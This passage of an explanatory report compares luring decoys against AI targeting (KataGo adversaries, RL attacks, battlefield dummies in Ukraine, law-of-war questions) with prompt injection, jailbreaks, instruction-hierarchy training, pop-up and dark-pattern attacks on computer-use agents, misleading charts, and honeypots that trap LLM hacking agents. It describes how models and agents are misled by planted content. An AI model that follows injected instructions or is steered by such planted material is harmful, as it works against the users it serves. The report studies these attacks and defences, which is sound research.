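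Human amateurs can beat the adversary at Go, but it exploits an error in KataGo's estimate of value. For most of a losing game, KataGo put its own chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. This is closer to luring than the humanoid experiments are, because the victim plays competently and its own high estimates lead it into a losing position. Unlike a decoy, the attack doesn't depend on hiding or faking information. Both players see the whole board, and KataGo misjudged what it saw. A drone could therefore have this kind of weakness even with better cameras.

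### Attempts to defend Go programs

KataGo's developers began training against the attack in December 2022. They started 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions where a ring was forming. By May 2023 the original adversary had lost all 50 test games against a version that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. It still used rings, but slightly differently.

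In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the first of those two, they alternately trained a defender against the latest attacker and an attacker against the latest defender for nine rounds. The second changed the type of network. Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which build up their picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such networks learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups, so Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

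After training each defence, the researchers searched for new attacks on it. The table gives the results. Only the 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the institute where several of the researchers work.

| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
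| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from taking one back. All the other successful attacks used rings. To a human player, the rings differ only slightly and are equally easy to deal with. The networks learned to handle the rings they had trained on, but couldn't reliably handle rings of another size or with other stones inside.

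The vision transformer was vulnerable too, so convolutional networks cannot be the only cause. It lost 2.5% of games even to the original adversary, which had never played against it. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likelier cause. A program that practises only against itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

When it searched 4,096 positions, the defender from the nine-round contest was largely safe from a newly trained attacker, whereas the undefended KataGo had lost almost every game with the same amount of search. Tseng and colleagues stress how little computing the attacks needed, and trained the new attacker with less than 5% of the defender's computing. But the defender's total includes the years of training that made it good at Go. Within the nine-round contest, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Resisting a known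 attack therefore takes less computing than finding it, but an attacker who can search again after every correction can respond last.

*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result outside games, from an attack on a network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. Retraining the network cut successful attacks on its main weak point from 36,610 to 1,339, but also lowered its accuracy on ordinary data from about 96% to 94.5%. A new attacker, trained from scratch, then found a different weak point that accounted for most of its successful attacks.

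### Go programs in 2026

KataGo had added support for transformer networks by the summer of 2026, but no one seems to have published a test of a KataGo transformer against newly trained adversaries. Tseng and colleagues' result suggests that changing the type of network won't be enough to remove the weakness. However, their transformer had far less training than KataGo's networks, so the result isn't a reliable estimate of how often an attack would now succeed. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specialised versions, Go networks in general are still weaker in positions with very large groups, and work on blind spots continued through 2025.

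In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. Shin began each game with a two-stone advantage, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. In the deciding game, Shin avoided complicated fights and secured territory. This was sound, ordinary play with a head start, so the result is no evidence that the ring attack still works.

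### Letting a language model design the attacker's reward

An attacker rewarded only for winning has to discover its victim's weaknesses by chance. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, used the language model GPT-4o to write more informative rewards. Given a description of the task, GPT-4o proposes four reward formulas, and the researchers briefly train an attacker on each. GPT-4o then compares the results and picks the best formula as the starting point for four more. The process took four rounds and 32 calls to GPT-4o. For sumo, the resulting formula rewards the attacker for staying upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing its opponent, and puts more weight on aggression as the attacker begins to win.

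In a second stage, the attacker looks for critical states, the moments when a bad action by the victim does the most damage. To find them, Jiang and colleagues replaced some of the victim's actions with random ones. This raised the victim's failure rate by 3 to 6 percentage points at randomly chosen moments, depending on the task, compared with 23 to 35 points at critical states. The attacker then gets extra reward at those states for making small changes in what the victim observes that cause large changes in its next action.

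| Task | Reward for winning only | Reward by GPT-4o | GPT-4o and critical states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo | 37% | 60% | 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 80% | 85% |
| Penalty shoot-out | 68% | 87% | 91% |
| Merging onto a motorway | 33% | 53% | 60% |
| Leaving a motorway | 28% | 51% | 55% |
| Cutting in from a slip road | 27% | 51% | 54% |

Most of the improvement came from the rewards, but the comparison may overstate the new method's advantage. The attacker rewarded only for winning follows Gleave and colleagues' approach, yet it reached 51% in You Shall Not Pass, where they had reported 86%. The two teams may have used different victims or amounts of training. Jiang and colleagues' attacker also sees everything the victim observes, which an opponent on the ground normally wouldn't.

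The critical states matter for luring because they show that a policy is more vulnerable at some moments than at others. The strategically timed attack relied on this, and in Rahmani and colleagues' grid a single false reading at an early turning point caused most of the damage. A crew with one dummy would likewise do better to put it where the drone has to choose between two valleys than beside a route it has already chosen.

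### From unlimited practice to a few sightings

None of these attacks used a decoy, and none of the victims was an air-combat or drone-swarm policy. A crew facing real drones would also have far less practice than these attackers had. Gleave and colleagues' adversaries trained for 20 million steps. If a drone made ten decisions a second and each encounter lasted five minutes, 20 million steps would take about 6,700 encounters. Wang and colleagues' attack on KataGo needed even more training.

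An opponent who captures a drone may be able to copy the network from its computer and practise against it as often as they like, without waiting for encounters. Wang and colleagues had roughly this access to KataGo. The opponent would still need a simulator. The rules of Go are enough to simulate the game perfectly, but a drone simulator has to produce camera images realistic enough that a lure that works in simulation also works on the real drone. An error in the simulated light or terrain could lead the search to a weakness that the real drone doesn't have.

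An opponent without a copy of the policy could search for attacks on a similar one and hope that they transfer. The ring adversary trained on KataGo won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. A 6% success rate is a serious flaw in a program that millions of people can play, but a crew that sees only a few drones could hardly use it or even notice it. A lure that works 6% of the time is more likely than not to fail ten times in a row, and the crew would probably give it up.

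People used the ring attack against other programs far more successfully than the adversary did. An expert Go player on Wang's team learned the attack by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server without a computer's help. The same player also beat Leela Zero, and others have since used rings against several more programs. The expert could adapt the attack to each program because they understood what kind of position the programs misjudge, while the adversary had only learned to beat one opponent.

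For drones, the equivalent would be a weakness that a person can put into words, such as a habit of flying to the ends of tracks. A crew that knew of one could use it at the first sighting, but finding one is harder. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the rings before their search found them. A few sightings are therefore probably enough to use a known weakness but not to discover a subtle one.

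What attackers learn about a policy can also go out of date. All of these searches depend on the target policy staying the same, and KataGo's developers made the original ring attack almost useless within months by training on examples of it. Wang and colleagues noticed the change because they could play against the new version, and they had the computing power to search again. A decoy crew might not learn that the drone's owner had retrained the policy until the next drone flew past the dummy.

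## What wartime decoys show about machine targeting

Soldiers who set out decoys imitate what they think the enemy is looking for and watch how the enemy reacts. They can't practise for millions of rounds against a copy of the enemy's software. For most of history, decoys were meant to mislead people. Reports from Ukraine in 2026 also describe attempts to mislead machines, but none gives a measured effect.

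### Decoys for human eyes

Dummy equipment helped to hide the Allies' plans before the Normandy landings of 1944. *To Survive, Deceive* (Hémez, 2021) opens with a photograph of four men carrying what appears to be a 30-ton Sherman tank. During the landings, the Allies dropped parachute dummies nicknamed "Ruperts" over several inhabited parts of Normandy to draw German troops away from the beaches. *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Corn, 2026) uses the Ruperts to show that misdirecting an enemy towards civilians is an old legal problem.

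Other deceptions misled the enemy about a real target instead of adding a false one. In 1917 the artist Norman Wilkinson devised "dazzle" paint for British ships. Its strongly contrasting shapes made it harder for a submarine crew to judge a ship's distance, course and speed through a periscope, and the crew needed all three to aim a torpedo. The FlyTrap umbrella also works by spoiling an estimate.

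US doctrine still treats a person as the target of deception. According to *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025), it regards the enemy's sensors as a way to get false information to a decision-maker, who must take a specific action as a result. NATO doctrine adds that the enemy must be able to confirm the false story with its own sources. Ryan and Singer also distinguish deception that makes the enemy less certain from deception that makes a wrong alternative more attractive, as a lure does.

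A drone that selects its own targets doesn't fit this doctrine well, because the recogniser that receives the false information also triggers the action. No officer checks the dummy against other reports before the drone turns towards it. This may make a drone easier to deceive than a headquarters, although officers can also be deceived by false stories that a drone's camera wouldn't register.

Maurin (2026) tells one such story in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*. In January 2025, in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, Maurin made a radio call that the Russians were sure to overhear. He pretended to be in a trench that his side might already have lost, and asked for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker with an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, and searching the trench, which revealed who held it. This is a single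 episode told by a participant, but Maurin could watch the reaction as it happened. The reports of decoys meant for machines contain no comparable observation.

### Striped lorries

In late May 2026, pictures of Russian military lorries painted with bold black-and-white patterns began to appear online. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified two designs, zebra stripes and swirling leaf shapes. The paint was probably meant to fool a machine, though this is the interpretation of bloggers and outside experts. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 article, cites a Russian blogger who said the paint was meant to confuse the Hornet, a US-made strike drone that Ukraine uses against supply vehicles.

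The idea is plausible because a recogniser learns to associate colours, textures and shapes with the label "lorry", and the stripes change some of them. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace expert at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, that the paint makes a vehicle look unlike the images the network was trained on. The network might then miss the lorry, or detect it with too little confidence to justify an attack.

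Nobody has published a measurement of the effect, and there are reasons to doubt it. One of the Russian bloggers thought the paint was unlikely to affect modern algorithms. Thermal cameras detect heat, which paint may barely change. A striped lorry is also easier for a person to spot than a green one. On the Hornet, the software may flag an object, but a person reportedly makes the final choice, after which the drone flies in by itself. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises strikes. If so, the stripes could stop the software from flagging a lorry, but an operator who saw the lorry could still select it.

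The stripes are meant to hide a vehicle, but they could become a lure if the other side trains its drones to recognize them. Humphreys expects the network would need retraining on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern. Newdick suggests that a drone could be trained to target the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. But a drone trained this way might also attack a striped wreck, which would make a cheap decoy. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, warned in the France 24 article that such a network might also flag a similar-looking logo on a civilian vehicle.

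Before the stripes, Russia began laying tyres on the wings of its bombers in 2023. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models had difficulty recognising an aircraft covered in tyres. The remark is better evidence than a blogger's guess, but it included no error rate and doesn't show that any weapon missed because of the tyres. Russia also used actual lures, according to RFE/RL, painting aircraft and submarines on the ground at its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete. The article does not say whether any missile hit one.

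### Mannequins by the road

The clearest report of a lure for autonomous drones is *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026), a November article on the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi. It describes mannequins in military gear beside roads in occupied territory, imitating the mobile teams that Russia uses to shoot down drones. The pictures came from the Telegram channel Exilenova+, whose analysts thought the mannequins were "likely" an attempt to counter drones that find and attack targets by themselves.

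The same mannequins could serve other purposes. Ukrainian drone operators had been attacking real fire teams since at least May, so the Russians might equally have wanted to deceive human operators. Or they might have hoped to keep drones away, since a cautious pilot who sees an air-defence team may choose another road, although a drone trained to attack such teams would fly towards the mannequins. The article reports no strike on a mannequin and no change in the drones' routes.

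Lenta.ru's *Офицер рассказал о помогшем продвижению российских войск трюке с манекенами в камуфляже* (2026) relays an account from the Russian army's newspaper in which a battalion chief of staff says that soldiers took mannequins in camouflage into the city of Kostiantynivka and that the trick helped the advance. But an officer praising his own side's methods in an army newspaper is hardly a neutral source, and an advance has many causes. We can infer little about drones with machine vision from his claim.

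### A launcher left in plain sight

In December, Ukraine's 42nd Brigade published footage of a dummy Kozerog launcher at a Russian position. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* reports the brigade's view that Russian troops put such dummies where drones will easily see them and hide the real weapons nearby. The dummies are meant to fool the human operators who search for the gun after Russian artillery fires. The Russians hope these operators will stop looking once they find the dummy.

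The brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, described a second example, in which Russian troops disguised a damaged tank as the one that had been firing, while the working tank stood in a better-camouflaged shelter nearby. Neither example includes a count of how often decoys deceived operators. The brigade could also report the dummy launcher only after recognizing it as a fake, so such reports will tend to leave out the decoys that worked best.

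Placing a dummy near a hidden launcher could also work against an autonomous drone, since the hidden launcher doesn't compete with the dummy as a target. But once the Ukrainians know that dummies stand close to the weapons they protect, they can search for the real weapon near any dummy they find.

*Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reports that Russia has imported about €110 million worth of inflatable aircraft, tanks, launchers and other equipment, mostly from China, under a customs code that points to plastic sheeting. The full-size inflatables attract Ukrainian reconnaissance drones, and some also imitate heat and radio emissions. The customs figure, from the trade-data company Import Genius, measures spending, so it doesn't show how many drones the inflatables deceived, or whether they deceived the software or the person watching the video.

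To measure a dummy's effect on machine targeting, someone would have to count the drones that came within sight of it, those that turned towards it, and those that would have flown there anyway. Neither the crew nor the drone's owner is likely to have all three figures. Controlled trials avoid this problem, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a programme for testing military AI.

### What a cheap decoy costs the other side

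Unlike decoys that lure a drone to a chosen place, flying decoys draw fire. Since 2024, Russia has sent unarmed drones along with armed ones in its attacks on Ukraine. The unarmed drones look enough like the armed ones on radar that defenders treat them as threats. Ukraine has also built a long-range decoy to exhaust Russian air defences.

According to Maurin, a Russian decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. He also cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in some attacks. Suppose 100 drones arrive, 50 of them decoys that cost $10,000 each, and the defender can't tell which are decoys. If the defender fires one interceptor at each drone and never misses, the costs are as follows.

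| Price of one interceptor | Spent on the 50 decoys | Spent for each armed drone stopped | Spent on decoys for each dollar they cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | $125,000 | $5,000 | $0.25 |
| $500,000 | $25 million | $1 million | $50 |
| $3 million | $150 million | $6 million | $300 |

The first row uses the price of the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone. With Stings, the attacker loses more on the decoys than the defender spends on shooting them down. Maurin says Ukraine developed cheaper interceptors because of the lopsided exchange. The comparison leaves out misses, the crews' work and the chance that an army will run short of interceptors before money.

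A high ratio doesn't mean that the defender was wrong to fire. If a share f of the drones are decoys and an interceptor costs c, stopping one armed drone costs

c / (1 − f).

When half the drones are decoys and the defender can't tell which, shooting down each armed drone costs, on average, twice the price of an interceptor. Firing at an unidentified drone is still worth the money if an armed one would cause more damage than that. With a $500,000 interceptor, the damage would have to exceed $1 million, and a strike on a power station could easily cause that much.

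The formula also gives the value of telling the two apart. A perfect recogniser would save the defender f × c per arriving drone, which is $250,000 with the $500,000 interceptor but only $1,250 with a Sting. A defender with cheap interceptors can therefore shoot at everything and has less need for a recogniser that an opponent might deceive.

The cost exchange is much less favourable for a dummy on the ground, because the drone that attacks it may also be cheap. A Hornet costs $6,000, according to RFE/RL. Even at one dollar to the euro, Russia spent the price of more than 18,000 Hornets on inflatables, so they are unlikely to repay their cost through wasted drones alone.

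Decoys can repay their cost by saving real equipment. If a launcher is worth $1 million, a $20,000 dummy pays for itself once it raises the launcher's chance of survival by two percentage points. But no one has measured how much decoys improve survival, and a hit on a dummy saves nothing if the drone would never have found the launcher.

### Whether classifiers are worth deceiving

Maurin wants armies to direct their deception at machines as well as commanders. He argues that sensors now make it nearly impossible to move unseen, so an army must create false activity alongside its real movements. Software increasingly does the sensing and classifying before any person decides, and a decoy could mislead it or slow it down. Maurin founded Fog Defence, a company that develops electronic decoys, so he would gain if armies took his advice. He calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal,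 not an observed result", and notes that not every army's targeting is automated.

He expects a new kind of decoy to work best the first time it is used against a classifier. Once the enemy trains the classifier on confirmed examples, it will recognise the fake. In his worst case, the enemy still spends some attention on the decoy before rejecting it. The 42nd Brigade's experience suggests a worse outcome, in which a recognised fake leads the enemy to the hidden weapon.

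Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, were more sceptical about attacks on military classifiers. For *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, they looked at research published up to 2020 and ran their own experiments. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk to the US military than academic papers implied. Such attacks require a lot of knowledge about the target network and are difficult to carry out in the field, and there are often cheaper and more effective ways to hide something. Combining several kinds of sensor reduces the risk further.

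One of the RAND researchers' experiments supports the argument about attackers' knowledge less than their conclusion suggests. They attacked a simple network that labelled small photographs correctly 73% of the time. An attack made with complete knowledge of the network cut its accuracy to 8%, and one made without the training data or the network's design cut it to 18%. The researchers use these figures to show that knowledge helps, but they also accept that either result would be enough to disrupt the network's owner. However, the attacks altered digital pictures, not real vehicles.

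RAND's conclusion is compatible with Maurin's proposal, because the study dealt only with hiding and left decoys for later work. But if simple methods beat computed patterns at hiding a vehicle, an inflatable launcher may beat a printed pattern that only a neural network mistakes for a launcher. Building the inflatable requires no knowledge of the network, and it may deceive the human operator too.

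The argument about several sensors applies less well to cheap drones. In RAND's scenario, the owner combines optical images, radar and intercepted signals, and people review every detection, so a dummy has to pass all of these checks. A drone that relies on a camera, like the autonomous Molniya, is probably far easier to fool, particularly if nobody reviews the target it selects.

RAND also describes using decoys to produce large numbers of false detections, which would occupy the people who review them until the owner had to ignore the software altogether. This would protect the real equipment even if no drone flew to a decoy. But it would end any chance of luring, because the crew in the valley needs the enemy to keep trusting its recogniser.

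Maurin and the RAND researchers expect the owner to adapt. RAND estimates that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and installing a software update takes hours, while noticing the deception depends partly on luck. A decoy that leaves no sign of its success may therefore keep working much longer than one that appears in a brigade's video.

People who sell drone guidance have an interest opposed to Maurin's. In October, LB.ua interviewed Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, about AI-guided drones and whether dummies can mislead them. According to the headline, he believes the development of these drones can no longer be stopped, and in the interview he explained why jamming may be losing its effect. His company benefits if customers believe that AI guidance works in battle, so his opinion of dummy targets, like Maurin's, is no substitute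 for a test.

### Permitted ruses and duties to civilians

The law of war allows most deception. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, permits ruses of war. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) notes that a manual on air and missile warfare counts false optical, acoustic and electronic signals as ruses. A dummy launcher in a field is therefore normally lawful. If a drone strikes it, the drone's owner is usually still the attacker, just as the side that drops a bomb is still the attacker when a trick makes the bomb miss.

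Responsibility is harder to assign when the deception sends a weapon towards civilians. Kwik, who writes about countermeasures designed against AI, bases the answer on what the deceiver intended and could foresee. Someone who makes a weapon strike its owner's troops is carrying out an attack, because violence is the purpose. Making it strike civilians is also an attack, and an unlawful one. If the deceiver only wants the weapon to waste its shots on imaginary tanks, the countermeasure counts as an attack when harm is reasonably foreseeable. Hiding from the weapon normally doesn't count as an attack.

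Whether the deceiver counts as an attacker determines what they must do beforehand. An attacker must check that the weapon will strike a lawful target, must not proceed if the expected civilian harm is excessive, and must take feasible steps to reduce that harm. A deceiver who isn't an attacker has only the more general duties to distinguish civilians from military targets, take constant care to spare civilians, and protect them from the effects of attacks. A crew that puts its dummy in an empty clearing therefore faces little legal risk, but one that puts it beside an occupied farmhouse may breach even the general duties and, on Kwik's view, may have become the attacker.

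The *Oslo Manual*, a non-binding statement of the law by experts, shifts responsibility less readily than Kwik does. It says that someone who seizes control of a weapon becomes responsible for its use, according to the degree and duration of that control. It applies the same principle to someone who interferes only partly but intends the weapon to hit a chosen target or to strike indiscriminately. If indiscriminate strikes are foreseeable but not intended, it says only that the interference may conflict with the general duties. Kwik goes further because the weapon's owner often can't detect the interference in time, and somebody should have an attacker's duties towards the civilians nearby.

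Corn doubts that corrupting an enemy's decisions amounts to controlling its weapon. If it did, the side that launched the weapon could arguably escape its duty to take precautions. Kwik answers that the owner must still monitor its systems and ensure they are reliable, even when the deceiver counts as the attacker, but only against countermeasures it could foresee and identify. The owner of a drone with no radio link can't intervene after launch, so it has to meet most of that duty by testing the drone and choosing where to send it. Even a small error matters in a city, as it did in the Zaporizhzhia strike.

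Harm is also harder to foresee when it happens later. Kwik considers corrupting training data less likely to count as an attack, because the person who does it can't know where the owner will use the weapon. The same reasoning would apply to a crew whose dummies are recorded as real launchers in the drone's training data. The crew can foresee harm to a farmhouse next to its dummy, but not which village a badly trained drone might strike months later.

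### Perfidy against a machine

Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means making the enemy believe that someone has legal protection and then betraying that belief. Pretending to surrender in order to open fire is a standard example. A dummy launcher is not perfidious, because it looks like something the enemy may attack. A legal problem arises when someone disguises a real weapon so that a drone's software classifies it as an ambulance.

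Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can commit perfidy against software. In 2024, Kwik favoured the view that the rule protects human belief, and that a machine executing its program can't be deceived in the legal sense. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), Kwik, Samuel White and Dora Velenczei argue for a broader reading, based on whether the system held its fire because of a false sign of protection. Their example is a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits humanitarian identification codes, passes an automated defence and then releases attack drones that kill people.

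The argument covers only deliberate deception that leads to human harm, so it would not apply to a weapon that posed as an ambulance only to escape attack. Its main reason is practical. The more reliably a drone spares whatever it classifies as medical, the more an enemy gains by posing as medical. If the law allowed this, armies would have a reason to build drones that ignore signs of protection.

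## How luring differs from prompt attacks on language models

A prompt attack misleads a language model through what it reads, much as decoys mislead a drone through what it sees. Researchers have studied prompt attacks far more than luring, and AI companies train their models to resist them. But much of that training teaches a model whose orders to follow, which wouldn't help a drone that flies to a dummy launcher, because it is already following its owner's orders.

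The two main kinds of prompt attack differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model break its provider's rules, for example by presenting a forbidden request as part of a story. In a prompt injection, a third party targets the user by placing instructions in something the model will read while working for the user, such as a web page or email. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares prompt injection to phishing.

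Prompt injection works because applications usually give the model its task and the data it needs as one text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p ‖ d), where the model F receives the prompt p, which describes the task, followed by the data d. If the task is to fix a bug and d is a bug report, whoever wrote the report can add an instruction, and nothing prevents the model from treating it as part of the task.

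### Five points of comparison

Suppose a drone carries a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text, and the drone's owner has told the model to find missile launchers. An adversary could use a prompt injection, such as a sign on the ground with written instructions to stop searching and land, or a decoy, such as a dummy launcher in the same place.

| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Luring |
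|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker supplies | A request | Instructions inside material the model reads | A false target |
| What the model mistakes it for | A request it may grant | An instruction it should follow | A real target |
| Whether the assigned goal changes | The user sets the goal, but the provider's limits fail | Yes, the attacker's goal replaces it or joins it | No |
| Access the attacker needs | An ordinary user's | A place where the model will read | A place where the agent will look |
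| Measure of success | Share of attempts that produce forbidden output | Share of trials in which the model does what the attacker wrote | Share of encounters in which the agent goes to the chosen place, compared with the share that would have gone anyway |

Injection and luring need much the same access. They differ most in that injection replaces the drone's goal, while luring leaves it unchanged. After a successful injection, the owner could see from the drone's behaviour that it had stopped looking for launchers. A lured drone would still be looking for launchers and would report a decoy as one.

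### Instructions and beliefs

A simple model of a decision separates the two attacks. An agent that observes o and considers an action a expects a reward of

Σ P(s | o) × R(s, a),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world s, P is how likely the agent thinks each state is, and R is what the action is worth in that state. An injected instruction changes R, because it gives the agent something else to achieve. A decoy changes P. If the drone gives a dummy an 86% chance of being a launcher worth 10 points, it expects 8.6 points from flying there, and it is pursuing exactly what its owner wanted. Language models don't literally calculate this sum, but a defence that protects R may do nothing for P.

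The best-known defence of R is the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the version that OpenAI uses. The system message from the model's provider ranks highest, followed by the application's developer, the user, and finally the results of tools such as web searches. The model starts with the set B₀ of all possible responses and goes down the ranking. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that the instructions at level i allow, then

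Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model should therefore follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it can do so without disobeying a higher-ranking one. If the user asks for a search and a web page contains an instruction to stop searching, the model cannot do both, so it should ignore the page's instruction.

Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini to follow this rule. A second model wrote conflicting messages, tried them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them, and a short program checked whether each response obeyed the higher-ranking instruction. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness against people who adapted their attacks to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, winning 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down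 from 71%.

A dummy launcher contains no instruction, so in this scheme it rules out no responses and creates no conflict for the hierarchy to resolve. "Fly to the launcher" is still an allowed response, and it is what the owner asked for. The training doesn't address the drone's mistake either. The program rewards responses for things like keeping a PIN secret or using a required format, so a model could earn the maximum reward without ever judging whether an object or a statement was genuine. The training might make a model more wary of untrusted material in general, but testing that would require false information that contains no orders.

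The most effective injections may already depend on false information. *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT that worked 50% of the time when the user asked for research based on the day's emails. According to OpenAI, filters that sort inputs into malicious and ordinary ones usually miss such fully developed attacks, because spotting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. An earlier OpenAI post, quoted in Fortune (2025), described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". If an effective injection is partly a lie, the boundary between injection and luring is less sharp than the table suggests.

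### Distracting agents that use a computer

Computer-using agents look at a screen and click, type and scroll on a user's behalf. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) added pop-up windows to two standard tests of these agents. The agents clicked the pop-ups 86% of the time on average, and their task success fell by 47%. Telling them to ignore pop-ups didn't help. Like a decoy, a pop-up draws the agent to it, but a click alone doesn't show whether the agent treated the window as an instruction or as a step in its task.

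Ordinary interruptions can also disturb an agent without steering it toward a particular action. *AgentHijack* (2026) includes pop-ups and changes of screen resolution among its test conditions. *ENVS* (2026) describes a test with 153 sources of background activity, such as notifications and another person's work in a different program, none of which can make the task impossible. An agent that fails under these conditions has been distracted, which is closer to being jammed than to being lured.

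Dark patterns are website designs that steer visitors toward a particular outcome, such as an unwanted purchase or sign-up. For *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) built 600 web tasks containing dark patterns and collected another 100 from real websites. On the built tasks, the dark patterns led to the unwanted outcome in 59.6% to 78.5% of attempts, depending on the agent, compared with 31.0% for people. When the researchers removed the dark patterns, that outcome never occurred. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3.

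Some of these designs work without changing what the agent believes about the options. For instance, a site may preselect expensive shipping, and the agent fails to deselect it. Others resemble decoys because they supply false evidence of value, such as invented reviews or a notice that many people are viewing an item. This kind succeeded in 60.0% to 94.1% of attempts with agents, compared with 17.7% with people. Cuvin and colleagues report that larger models, and models that reason for longer, are more susceptible. In their main comparison, however, the dark patterns steered GPT-5 less often than the older GPT-4o, so the trend is not simple.

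A test with misleading charts comes closest to a decoy. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses 140 pairs of web tasks in which an agent reads a chart and then submits a decision, such as which region should get priority. The tasks in each pair differ only in the chart, which is clear in one and misleading in the other, though the true answer can still be worked out from the misleading one. Neither chart contains an instruction to the agent. The form for submitting the decision offers the correct action, the action the misleading chart suggests, and an irrelevant one.

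| Model | Success with clear charts | Success with misleading charts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 83.6% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.9% | 48.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 77.9% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 76.4% | 28.6% |
| Average of all 13 models | 77.4% | 43.2% |

The models failed 689 times with a misleading chart after succeeding with the clear version of the same chart. In 616 of these cases they chose the action the misleading chart suggested, in 25 they chose the irrelevant action, and in 48 they ran out of steps. The chart had suggested 96% of the wrong actions they submitted, whereas a merely confused agent would have split its mistakes more evenly. Like a decoy, the charts redirected the agents without changing their task.

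Warnings helped little. A general warning about misleading charts raised the success rate of six models from 40.8% to 45.6%. When GPT-5.4 was given a written procedure for checking charts, it solved 20 tasks it had failed without the procedure, but failed 17 it had solved without it. An agent told to distrust charts still has to work out which chart is wrong and how. Similarly, a drone warned about dummies would still have to work out which targets were fake.

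### Decoys for hacking agents

Computer security has its own decoys, called honeypots. These fake systems have no legitimate use, so anyone who connects to one looks suspicious. In late 2024, Reworr and Volkov began using them to detect hacking agents run by language models (*LLM Agent Honeypot*, 2024). *Say Shibboleth* (2026) explains that the early designs hid prompt injections in the honeypot, which made an attacking agent reveal itself or sabotage its own work. Developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions, and two later systems, AgentSnare and AgentTrap, use luring instead. They keep the agent busy with fake files, services and responses that fit what it has already done.

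In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested ordinary fake assets that contained no hidden instructions. An agent had to export records from a mock database. In two exploratory sessions, a small model ignored a fake backup file and a fake internal service, found a real key that the system had leaked, and exported the records in six requests.

Ghifiardi then moved the bait to where the real key had been. The new bait was a fake key that raised an alarm when used. Another small model, Qwen 3.5 with 4 billion parameters, attacked the system 20 times under each of three conditions.

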